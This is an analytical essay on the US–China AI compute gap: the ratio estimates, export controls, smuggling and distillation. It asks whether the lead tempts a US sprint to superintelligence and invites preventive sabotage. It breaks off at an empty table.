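# Whether an American compute lead tempts the United States to sprint to superintelligence

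## What are the compute lead, the sprint and the sabotage threat?

American AI developers have several times as much computing power, or compute, as their Chinese rivals. Compute comes from specialised chips, mostly in data centres, that train and run AI models. Export controls account for part of the gap. Since October 2022 the United States, with some help from allies, has restricted the sale of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and related services to China. Some American strategists want to use this compute lead to reach superintelligence before China does and secure a lasting advantage. Others warn that China could see such an attempt coming and sabotage it, or argue that the United States would do better to use its lead to work carefully.

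### Compute, and why a border can stop it

Training an AI model takes a vast amount of arithmetic. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, contains an enormous number of adjustable values. In training, software repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, and shifts the values slightly to reduce it. With more chips, a developer can train a larger network on more data, and performance has improved fairly predictably with compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, trace the present era of AI to around 2010 to 2012, when researchers began to train networks on graphics chips. Developers also need chips after training, to run each copy of a model.

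Developers need data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute, and a better algorithm gets more out of the same chips. The inventors of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had roughly as much data and compute as earlier researchers.

Governments can withhold chips much more reliably than ideas, though. Once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can easily copy it, and copying it doesn't stop others from using it. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. A chip, by contrast, is in one place and does one job at a time, and whoever holds it can cut off everyone else's access.

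Very few firms can make the best chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, according to Sastry and colleagues. TSMC depends on a type of lithography machine that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and that took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Nvidia, an American company, had over 90% of the market for designing the graphics chips in data centres. The US government therefore needs the cooperation of only a few governments and companies to cut a country off from these chips.

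A Chinese firm can use chips without importing them by renting them over the internet from a data centre abroad, which is called remote access. It can also train its own model on the outputs of an American one. This method, called distillation, gives a follower some of the leader's abilities without the cost of repeating the leader's work.

Remote access also makes the compute lead harder to measure. One can count the chips on each country's soil, the chips each country's firms can use, or the chips of individual companies. Chips that a Chinese firm rents abroad count toward what Chinese firms can use but not toward the total inside China, so the ratio between the two countries depends on the method. The capability lead is a separate measure, the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. A country can have many times as many chips as its rival and still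 be only slightly ahead in what its models can do.

### Superintelligence and the sprint

Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a weaker notion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes it as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Arguments about racing often move from AGI to superintelligence on the assumption that the first would soon produce the second.

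That assumption rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors until no human work is necessary. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the full stage an "intelligence recursion" and illustrates it with a single AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Ten thousand copies would, on paper, do the work of a million researchers. The paper then assumes an overall speedup of only tenfold, which would still compress a decade of AI development into a year. If the cycle ran fast enough and did not soon level off, it would become what researchers call an intelligence explosion. The number of copies a developer can run depends on its chips, which is one way a compute lead might grow into a larger lead in AI capability.

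A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep them from catching up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea to debates about AI. The technology analyst Paul Triolo writes in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (Cairo Review, 2025) that Bostrom was asking whether AI development should be open or closed, and that the idea was applied to rivalry between great powers later. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its adversaries in many ways but their nuclear weapons would still deter it. Subnuclear dominance falls short of a decisive advantage, because a state that had it could not dictate terms to a nuclear power whose survival was at stake.

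A sprint is a deliberate national effort to reach superintelligence as fast as possible in order to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Fast progress by American companies is not a sprint unless the state has decided to pursue that goal. The companies compete to build more capable AI for profit, among other reasons, and would do so even if the government had no interest in superintelligence. The best-known proposal of roughly this kind came in 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The opposite course is pacing, which means deliberately advancing frontier AI more slowly than is possible, without stopping.

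Breakout time is how long a state would need to reach superintelligence once it decided to sprint. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a state needs to make enough fissile material for a bomb. More compute should shorten both the breakout time and the time a follower needs to catch up with a leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how long a pact to restrain AI could last, contains an example of catching up, in which the follower starts six months behind and breaks out at the start of a pause. It catches up in 12 months in the main example, but would need only 4.4 months with as much compute as the leader.

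### Preventive and pre-emptive action

The threat on the other side is preventive sabotage, which means disabling a rival's AI project by covert, cyber or military means before it can shift the balance of power. A state acts preventively when no attack is imminent but it fears what the rival may be able to do later, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's nuclear facility at Osirak in 1981. A state acts pre-emptively when it strikes first against an attack that is under way or about to begin. The standard example is Israel's 1967 strike on Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai desert. Strategists and lawyers largely accept pre-emption, but preventive war is a war of choice and much harder to defend.

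A training run is not an attack, so sabotage of an AI project is nearly always preventive rather than preemptive. Writers on AI often use these terms loosely. Triolo, in the Cairo Review, warns of "preemptive" strikes on data centres, though the fear is that a rival will get to AGI first. The distinction becomes hard to apply when a rival's AIs are visibly in the middle of an intelligence explosion. A government might then conclude that it would have no later chance to act, and Rendall and colleagues think a state would be most likely to risk nuclear war at this point.

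As a precedent for sabotage, Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They argue that rivals can already threaten one another's AI projects in a similar way, and they propose maintaining this as a deterrence regime, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. The leading state may also be tempted to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to deny a rival the benefits of AGI or to secure those benefits for themselves.

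### The dilemma

Export controls widen the American compute lead, which makes winning look possible and so tempts the United States to sprint. If rivals can see the sprint, they have a reason to sabotage it. If all of this holds, a policy that Washington adopted for its own security ends up endangering American data centres.

The size of AI hardware links the compute lead to the sabotage threat, because large clusters are hard to smuggle and hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, now a modest size, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that satellites could easily observe a Manhattan Project for AI in the desert. But a state could conceal a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a photograph of the building does not show which models run in it.

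People dispute every link, including whether controls widen the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings commentary for the claim that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress, because engineers with few chips learn to use them efficiently. This objection applies more to the capability lead than to the compute lead, since a laboratory that does more with fewer chips still has fewer chips. The same article cites work from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, on Chinese firms that redesign their products to avoid American components. That objection does apply to the compute lead, because a Chinese chip industry that no longer needed American parts could eventually close the gap.

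Whether a lead in chips brings victory within reach is also unsettled. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and that others think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Rendall and colleagues add that at most one side can win a race and that the winner might not be the United States.

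A government that thought it could win might still not sprint, because it would have to accept the danger of losing control of what it built. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control the likely result of a full-speed recursion, but they also fear that rivalry would push officials to take that risk anyway. Disbelief may be a stronger deterrent. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. They give this as one reason to doubt that states would start a preventive war, and it is an equally good reason to doubt that they would sprint.

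*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a critic of MAIM, argues that the sabotage threat is not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and because there is no obvious threshold for attacking.

The later events can also happen without the earlier ones. A government that believed it was behind might sprint out of fear. China might mistake ordinary commercial progress for a sprint and respond to it.

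### Three claims about the lead

Much of the argument does not distinguish between the claims that the lead makes a sprint possible, that it justifies a sprint, and that it causes officials to want one. Each claim needs different evidence. Whether a sprint is possible depends on chips, electricity, algorithms and time. Whether it is justified also depends on the likely gains, the danger of losing control, how rivals would react and what else the United States could do with its lead. Evidence that the lead causes officials to want a sprint has to come from what they have written, said and decided.

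A person can hold any of these views without the others. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, call an intelligence recursion a powerful lure for states but oppose a bid for monopoly. The Commission's 2024 recommendation shows that an official body wanted a crash programme, but not that the compute lead was the reason. A call to race may come from confidence in a lead or from fear of losing one, and only confidence would fit the idea that the lead tempts the United States to sprint.

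### "Super Intelligence" in federal documents

Anyone looking for such evidence in official statements must now account for a change in vocabulary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that makes "Super Intelligence", or SI, the federal term for artificial intelligence. The order covers the executive branch's correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. Technology executives signed a separate accord the same day, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026).

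Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the definition of Super Intelligence as "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in an existing statute. That statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set, including spam filters. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the order changes the terminology but not the scope of federal law. The definition may still change, because Trump gave the White House science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal one, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

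An official's use of the phrase therefore doesn't show an intention to build AI that outstrips humans. The State Department calls Pax Silica, an AI supply chain initiative, its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence". The Department of Energy has announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, and half of the 12 Office of Science projects in the announcement have "AI" in their descriptions. The guidance that the new Super Intelligence Task Force recently announced concerns compliance rather than a sprint.

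Spelling is a weak guide to what a speaker means. The industry usually writes "superintelligence" and the administration "Super Intelligence", but they sound the same in a speech. The date of a statement helps more, though the order is not a clean cut-off. Six days before it, Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, was already describing Trump's attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. For statements since then, the sensible test is to replace the phrase with "AI". If the sentence still makes sense, it is not evidence of a plan for superintelligence, and one has to look at what capabilities, money and chips the speaker is talking about. The order does not bind members of Congress, and Representative Ted Lieu of California has predicted that Congress will reserve "SI" for models at or near real superintelligence.

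## How large is the American compute lead, and will it last?

Most estimates from the last months of 2026 give the United States between seven and ten times China's compute. Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, which the Hoover Institution published in Freedom Frequency in November, puts the ratio at roughly 7 to 1. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, puts it at about 9 to 1. A December report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reportedly puts it at about 8 to 1 for the two countries overall and 10 to 1 for each country's top five labs.

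### What the ratios count

Rented chips cause much of the confusion. Suppose American firms have 80 units of compute, while Chinese firms have 8 at home and rent another 4 in Malaysia. An analyst who counts only the chips on Chinese soil gets a lead of 10 to 1, and one who counts every chip that Chinese firms can use gets less than 7 to 1. Wang and Parrack both compare the two countries, but a phrase like Wang's "compute capacity" could refer to either count. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a forecast from December 2026 by the research firm Rhodium Group, is more explicit. It compares the chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, and one of its scenarios starts from a ratio of 6 to 1. This method lowers the ratio because it leaves out the data centres that American firms run abroad but includes the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

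Comparisons between companies can come out higher or lower than the national ratio of 9 to 1. The institute puts the ratio for the top five labs at 10 to 1, while Parrack gives one leading American lab only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Both figures could be right, because the ratio depends on which companies are compared and how evenly each country spreads its chips. The company ratio is more useful while labs compete separately. If China pooled its compute in a single project and the United States did not, one American lab would be competing with all of China's compute, and the national ratio would badly overstate its advantage.

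Some of the larger estimates count only the chips added in a year, not the total in use. In October 2025 the Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China during 2026 if Washington banned all AI chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. The ratio would drop below 4 to 1 if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a scaled-down version of its best chip. Neither scenario happened, so neither ratio measures the present lead.

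In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate for the research institute Epoch AI that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. If Chinese developers had to rely on Huawei, the American compute lead would probably be much closer to 25 to 1 than to 8 to 1, but they also use many American-designed chips.

Huawei's output for all of 2026 looks smaller than China's supply of either rented or smuggled computing power. Huawei is expected to make 1.5 million chips this year, each about half as powerful as Nvidia's H100 from 2022, which is equivalent to about 750,000 H100s. Remote access to foreign clouds gives China the equivalent of 1 million H100s this year, according to South China Morning Post figures in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026),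 a report for the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, calculates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 in a large cluster draws about 1.25 kilowatts before cooling, so that much power would run roughly 1.2 million of them. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different analysts and the smuggled stock may have taken years to build up.

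| Estimate | Ratio | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Wang in Freedom Frequency, November 2026 | about 7 to 1 | Compute capacity of the two countries |
| Parrack, October 2026 | about 9 to 1 | AI compute of the two countries |
| Parrack, October 2026 | about 3.5 to 1 | One leading US lab and a Chinese counterpart |
| Institute for Progress, December 2026, as reported | about 8 to 1 | The two countries |
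| Institute for Progress, December 2026, as reported | about 10 to 1 | The top five labs on each side |
| Rhodium Group, December 2026 | 6 to 1 | Chips installed in the US and all compute available to Chinese firms |
| Somala and Bye, September 2026 | about 25 to 1 | Nvidia's and Huawei's production in 2026 |

### Why the best Chinese models are only months behind

The capability lead is much more modest. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put it at about six months in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Wang puts it at six to nine months. At the end of November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the gap at up to nine months, and *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) described a lead that was growing from between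 three and six months to nine.

In April 2026, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI wrote that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", which the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes with alarm. But Stanford's comparison also covered measures such as research papers and citations, which are weak evidence of how good each country's best model is. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee the same month that China's top models trailed by "several months or more" and that the United States had a clear lead in mathematics, reasoning, coding and long tasks.

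Converting the compute lead from a ratio into time makes it easier to compare with the research lead, which is measured in months. If the leader has R times the follower's compute and both stocks grow by a factor of g each year, the follower is log R / log g years behind. An 8-to-1 lead is therefore three years if compute doubles every year, and a year and a half if it quadruples. Parrack accordingly calls the compute lead "multiyear" and the research lead a matter of a few months. The difference between the two leads is smaller when the compute ratio is measured between companies. A lab with 3.5 times its rival's compute is about 22 months ahead if compute doubles each year, and 11 months ahead if it quadruples.

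Chinese labs can also concentrate their chips on a single training run. A country with an eighth of its rival's compute can match the rival's largest run, as long as that run takes up only a small part of the rival's total. It would then have fewer chips left for experiments and for running copies of the finished model to serve customers. OpenAI needed roughly 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, which also cites estimates that a single frontier model could take millions by 2030. Concentrating chips would no longer help much at that size, because one run could use up most of what China has.

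Two of the remaining explanations, smuggled and rented chips, make the true compute ratio smaller than a count of legal chips in China would suggest. A figure like Rhodium's already includes those chips, so they cannot explain why Chinese models do so well given that ratio. Distillation, efficiency and talent can explain it, because they let a lab get more capability from each chip.

Chinese firms rent computing power on a large scale. Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on export-controlled American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026). This was legal until November because the rules covered chip sales but not access over the internet. According to an October forecast in ServerNews, remote access will grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The forecast predates the Commerce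 Department's rule restricting remote access, which Kurland (2026) discusses in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Nanos and colleagues look for it in trade statistics. Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, while China records the country that made it. A server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore appears as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's records and as an import from Taiwan in China's. China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. The mismatch alone proves little, since such statistics never match exactly and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Prices are better evidence, because servers that pass through Indonesia and Malaysia average between $350,000 and $450,000 each, and only AI servers cost that much. Nanos and colleagues put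 the value of smuggled servers at a minimum of about $11 billion for 2026. Prosecutors have also brought cases, and Anthropic cites charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others over the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers.

Chinese labs can also get round the chip shortage through distillation, which means training their models on the answers of American ones. According to Anthropic, they open thousands of fraudulent accounts with American AI companies to collect these answers in bulk. American federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) say this is not the only explanation for their progress and point to efficiency. Anthropic is both a victim and a competitor of the labs it accuses, so it has an interest in making distillation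 sound decisive. Still, distillation fits the pattern of a follower that stays close without getting ahead, since a lab that learns from another's outputs has to wait for them.

Anthropic argues that better algorithms multiply the value of compute but cannot replace it, and that labs need chips to run the experiments that find them. If so, a Chinese lab can get more out of its chips for a time, but the lab with more chips should discover more improvements. The present gap doesn't show whether this is right, because Chinese labs have been using distillation, rented compute and efficiency gains all at once.

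China's researchers could make up for its shortage of compute, but the American compute lead draws some of them away. Anthropic calls the researchers in Chinese labs world-class, and Wang says that China has more researchers overall. Many of them leave for the United States, Wang adds, because American labs pay better and give them far more compute.

In November Washington and the American labs moved against smuggling, remote access and distillation at once. If these channels stay closed, the capability lead should grow over the next year or two, and if the lead doesn't grow, efficiency and talent must have mattered more than Anthropic thinks. In May Anthropic forecast that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. There are early signs of an effect on chips. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four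 Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

### What Chinese factories can make

With the other channels closed, China would depend on its own chips. The amount of compute a chipmaker produces is the number of chips it makes times the performance of each, and Huawei trails Nvidia on both. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make about 6 million. Huawei's flagship Ascend 950 has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300.

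Other estimates are similar or worse for Huawei. Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei at 5% of Nvidia's total compute in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even on the generous assumption that it makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million the year after. Anthropic gives the same 4% and 2% from an analysis of the two companies' roadmaps, so this may well be one estimate and not two. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, uses figures from the Institute for Progress that put Huawei at only 1% to 2% of American production in 2026. The institute credits Huawei with the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, whereas Somala and Bye's numbers imply about 214,000. It also compares Huawei with American production as a whole, and Google and Amazon now make large numbers of their own chips. ("American" here refers to the designer, since TSMC makes most of these chips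 in Taiwan.)

In these forecasts, Huawei's output rises but its share falls because Nvidia is growing faster. Feith expects the gap between the two companies' best chips, now fivefold to eightfold, to widen to perhaps 17-fold by 2027. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, in both chip performance and total output.

The main obstacle is lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. Export controls keep the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, therefore remains at the older "7-nanometre" generation and cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC. Somala and Bye do not expect Chinese replacements for these machines until after 2030. Huawei is trying to compensate by making its chips bigger, which raises costs and causes more defects, and by designing them for the less precise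 arithmetic that AI increasingly uses. It also plans to connect 8,192 chips in one system, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, but the connections between distant chips are slower. Huawei wants to stack layers of circuits from 2030, while Nvidia reportedly plans to do so in 2028 with better layers.

Memory is the other bottleneck. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply it with data fast enough to keep it busy. China cannot yet make this memory at scale, according to Anthropic.

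That matters for the most optimistic estimates of Chinese output, which count processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC's advanced capacity will grow from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls this conservative. In its baseline scenario, Huawei's Ascend chips use at most 20,000 of those wafers a month. If SMIC gave Huawei all of that capacity, it could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year. A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating. On this view China has plenty of room to expand, but a die still has to be made into a finished chip, and it can't be used to train a large model without memory. Low and high forecasts of Chinese output differ partly over whether the rest of the supply chain can keep up with SMIC.

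China's great advantage is electricity. It has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against about 200 in the United States, and has 39 nuclear plants under construction while the United States has none, according to Wang. Abundant power helps a country with inferior chips, because it can run more of them despite their inefficiency, but it cannot make up for a shortage of chips. In the United States, a shortage of power could leave firms with chips they cannot run. Any ratio above that counts chips by production does not account for this.

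Wang used to think China would win in the long run if it solved its chip problem, because it has nearly every other advantage. Wang is now more doubtful, and expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones.

### Rhodium's two futures

Rhodium Group has estimated how far American policy could change the gap. In its first scenario, President Trump takes a transactional approach, under which Chinese firms may rent American compute, but only through the large American cloud companies. The lead, as Rhodium measures it, peaks at 7:1 in 2027 and then shrinks. In the second scenario, the administration and Congress enforce strict controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the licences under which Nvidia sells China its H200 chip. The lead doubles from 6:1 to 12:1 in 2027. Its size after that depends mostly on China's own chip industry.

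| Rhodium's forecast for 2030 | Weak growth in Chinese chip output | Strong growth in Chinese chip output |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The jump to 17 to 1 makes enforcement look far more powerful when Chinese industry is weak, but this is largely an effect of dividing by a small number. Take the American installed base in 2030 as 100 units in all four cases. Under the transactional policy Chinese firms then have 20 or 33 units, and under strict enforcement they have 6 or 20. Enforcement thus takes away 13 or 14 units whether Chinese output is weak or strong. Success in the factories adds the same 13 or 14 units under either policy. So on Rhodium's numbers American policy and Chinese industry have about equal weight by 2030. (The American base would probably not be identical in all four cases, since chips that China cannot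 have may go to American buyers.)

The ratio of 5 to 1 appears twice in the table. Under the transactional policy with weak Chinese output, much of China's compute would be American chips that Chinese firms rent from American companies, and Washington could cut off access. Under strict enforcement with strong Chinese output, China would have nearly the same amount of compute, but most of it would be its own. A government that wanted to hold China back in a crisis would much prefer the first case. Those who want to sell to China, including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, make roughly this argument when they say that dependence on American compute gives the United States leverage.

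Both scenarios assume that Washington stops smuggling and unregulated remote access, which it has only begun to do. Rhodium thinks a "muddled path" between the two is most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the shifting influence of White House technology advisers will keep the government from committing to either. It gives no ratio for that outcome. If the policy were only partly enforced, China could keep much of its foreign compute and still have strong reason to build its own industry.

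### How much of the lead comes from export controls

Anthropic attributes the American compute lead to decades of innovation by companies in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, and to export controls under three presidential administrations. Few people dispute that both matter, but nobody has measured how large the lead would be without the controls.

The Institute for Progress's October 2025 estimates are the closest thing to an experiment on export controls. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States gains 31 times as much compute as China in a year. If China can buy one good chip, the B30A, the United States gains less than four times as much. A complete and perfectly enforced ban would therefore multiply the American advantage in new compute by about eight. Real controls leak, and they have perhaps doubled the lead, if it is actually around 8 to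 1 and B30A sales would have reduced it to under 4 to 1. This comparison is crude because the first ratio covers the whole stock of chips and the second covers only one year's new chips. Rhodium's figures for 2027 suggest that further tightening would have an effect of similar size, with a lead of 12 to 1 under strict enforcement and 7 to 1 without it.

The remaining factor of nearly four would not be due to investment and industry alone, because the rules on chipmaking equipment would still be in force. SMIC has had trouble moving beyond 7 nanometres because of those rules. But Beijing had been investing heavily in its chip industry for years before the controls began and still had not caught up, which suggests that the allied companies' head start would have mattered a great deal anyway.

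The best evidence that the American lead also reflects money is the gap in planned spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion this year, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans just over $53 billion over three years. That averages about $160 billion a year for each American company and $18 billion for Alibaba, a ratio of 9 to 1, which is the same as Parrack's ratio for compute. But export controls probably hold down Chinese spending too, because a company that cannot buy the chips it wants has less reason to set money aside for them, so the matching ratios don't show that China has fewer chips simply because it spends less. Chan's testimony names export controls and limited capital together as the constraints on Chinese labs, start-ups in particular.

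The Chinese government causes part of the shortage itself. Wang notes that it restricts purchases of Nvidia chips because it wants labs to buy domestic ones. The restrictions are meant to end the American lead eventually, but they add to it for now.

Export controls and American investment also reinforce each other, as CSIS points out when it describes controls as half of a paired strategy. Controls limit China's compute, while investment and partnerships increase America's, and the lead is the ratio of the two. If controls halve China's stock and investment doubles America's, the lead grows fourfold, and there is no correct way to say which caused the last doubling.

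### A lasting condition or a closing window

How long the American lead will last depends on which lead is meant. The lead in chip production looks secure until about 2030. To catch up, Huawei would have to make far more chips and far better ones, but it lacks the memory to make more and the machines to make better ones. Estimates of Huawei's production in 2026 range from 1% of all American production to 4% of Nvidia's alone. Somala and Bye, whose forecast extends furthest, expect Huawei to still be about four years behind in 2030.

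The American lead in the compute each side can use is less secure, because much of China's compute comes from American-designed chips, and how many it gets depends on decisions in Washington. A president can quickly license a chip or stop enforcing a rule. Rhodium's worst-case forecast still leaves the United States with three times China's compute in 2030, but that lead would not be large enough for an American lab to be careless about how it used its chips.

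The capability lead is the most fragile of the three. Parrack calls it "functionally illusory" if China can distil American models, steal their weights (the numbers that training produces, which make up the finished model) or copy the labs' secrets, because China could then close most of the gap overnight. China would still need chips to run stolen weights, so theft would end the capability lead without changing the compute lead.

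People who speak of a window often mean different things by it. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have a "narrow window to pull ahead" in AI infrastructure. Anthropic warns that the chance to lock in a capability lead may not last, but also says that the compute gap is widening. These statements are compatible if the window is the time before AI takes over the work of building its successors. The American lead could then last for ten years and still matter mainly in the next two. Rhodium asks whether full recursive self-improvement would give whoever is in front a decisive lead or whether its effects would play out gradually.

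Whether the lead lasts matters more for strategy than its exact size. If it lasts, the United States loses little by waiting. It can spend a year on security or on negotiations with Beijing and still have several times as many chips as China. If the lead is about to shrink, or will soon have provided whatever benefit it can, a government that believes superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage has a reason to hurry. It could also try to prolong the lead with tighter export controls, as Anthropic recommends.

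Tighter controls may not make the American lead last, however. In Rhodium's forecasts, the lead falls most steeply under strict enforcement if Chinese factories succeed, from 12 to 1 in 2027 to 5 to 1 in 2030. Officials who expected that fall would have more reason to rush in 2027 than officials under the transactional policy, whose lead would shrink from 7 to 1 to either 5 to 1 or 3 to 1. If Chinese factories fail, strict enforcement widens the lead to 17 to 1, and officials would have no reason to hurry. Huang and other opponents of the controls say that the controls push China towards self-reliance and so make its factories more likely to succeed. Anthropic sees little evidence of this, and the production estimates for 2026 and 2027 support its view, but they don't settle what happens by 2030, when the two columns of Rhodium's table differ most.

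## How could more chips become a decisive strategic advantage?

A country with more chips can run more experiments and more automated AI researchers, so its AI should improve faster. Its capability lead would then widen until it had economic and military power that its rivals could not counter. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects the early steps to form a self-reinforcing cycle, because a country with plenty of compute can train the best systems, deploy them widely and run the experiments that make the next ones more efficient. Analysts have made rough estimates of these early steps, but the step from better AI to dominance is supported mostly by argument.

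### From chips to research speed

AI research is largely trial and error. Researchers think of a change to a model's design or training, write the code, and need chips to test whether the change helps. China has less compute, so its labs can try fewer approaches, as RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out.

Research does not speed up in proportion to chips, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Parrack allows for this and estimates that a leading American lab with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart would do research about 1.9 times as fast, if both labs' AI were equally capable. The square root of 3.5 is 1.87, so the estimate implies that speed grows roughly as the square root of compute, and that a lab would need about four times the chips to go twice as fast.

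Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives nearly the same answer:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If two labs have equal labour but one has 3.5 times the compute, that lab progresses about 1.8 times as fast (3.5^0.45). The agreement is only partly reassuring, because nobody has measured how fast two otherwise identical labs progress with different numbers of chips.

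The formula also shows why chips may matter more as AI improves. Today most research labour is human, or human with AI assistance, so a lab cannot use spare chips to add researchers. Once AI can do the whole job, a lab with 3.5 times the chips could have 3.5 times the labour as well as 3.5 times the experiments. Because the two exponents add up to 1, the lab would then progress 3.5 times as fast, minus whatever it lost to duplicated work.

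*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that AI companies limit the share of their compute that goes to making models more capable. It estimates that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Its example company spends 64% of its compute this way, so the cap would cut that compute by a factor of 4.3, which would roughly halve research speed under the square-root rule. This is consistent with the one-year delay if the explosion would otherwise be about a year away.

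A follower can try to make up for having fewer chips with better methods, but Epoch AI explains that if a method helps both sides equally, a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold. Better methods close the gap only if they help the follower more than the leader, or if the follower gets the leader's discoveries without having to run the experiments.

### A seven-month lead after one year

Suppose a Chinese lab is seven months behind an American lab that does research 1.9 times as fast. Over the next year, the American lab makes as much progress as the Chinese lab would make in 22.8 months. The lead grows by 10.8 months, from 7 to about 18, so the Chinese lab would need about 18 more months at its own pace to reach the level the American lab had at the end of the year.

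This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that the speed ratio holds for the whole year, that the leader does not run out of easy improvements before the follower does, and that nothing leaks.

If Chinese agents stole the weights of the American lab's newest model on the last day of the year, the American lead would fall from 18 months to almost nothing. The lab would still have more chips, and could build a new lead of about 11 months over the following year if it lost nothing else.

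Distillation is slower and less complete, because a lab can only learn from a model it can question. If the Chinese lab could reproduce every American model six months after its release, it would never be more than six months behind the released models, however fast the American lab moved. The American lab could prevent this by keeping its best models to itself, but it would lose the revenue they would earn, and the models could still be stolen.

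| Illustration: a seven-month lead, one year later | American research speed (Chinese lab = 1) | Lead |
|---|---|---|
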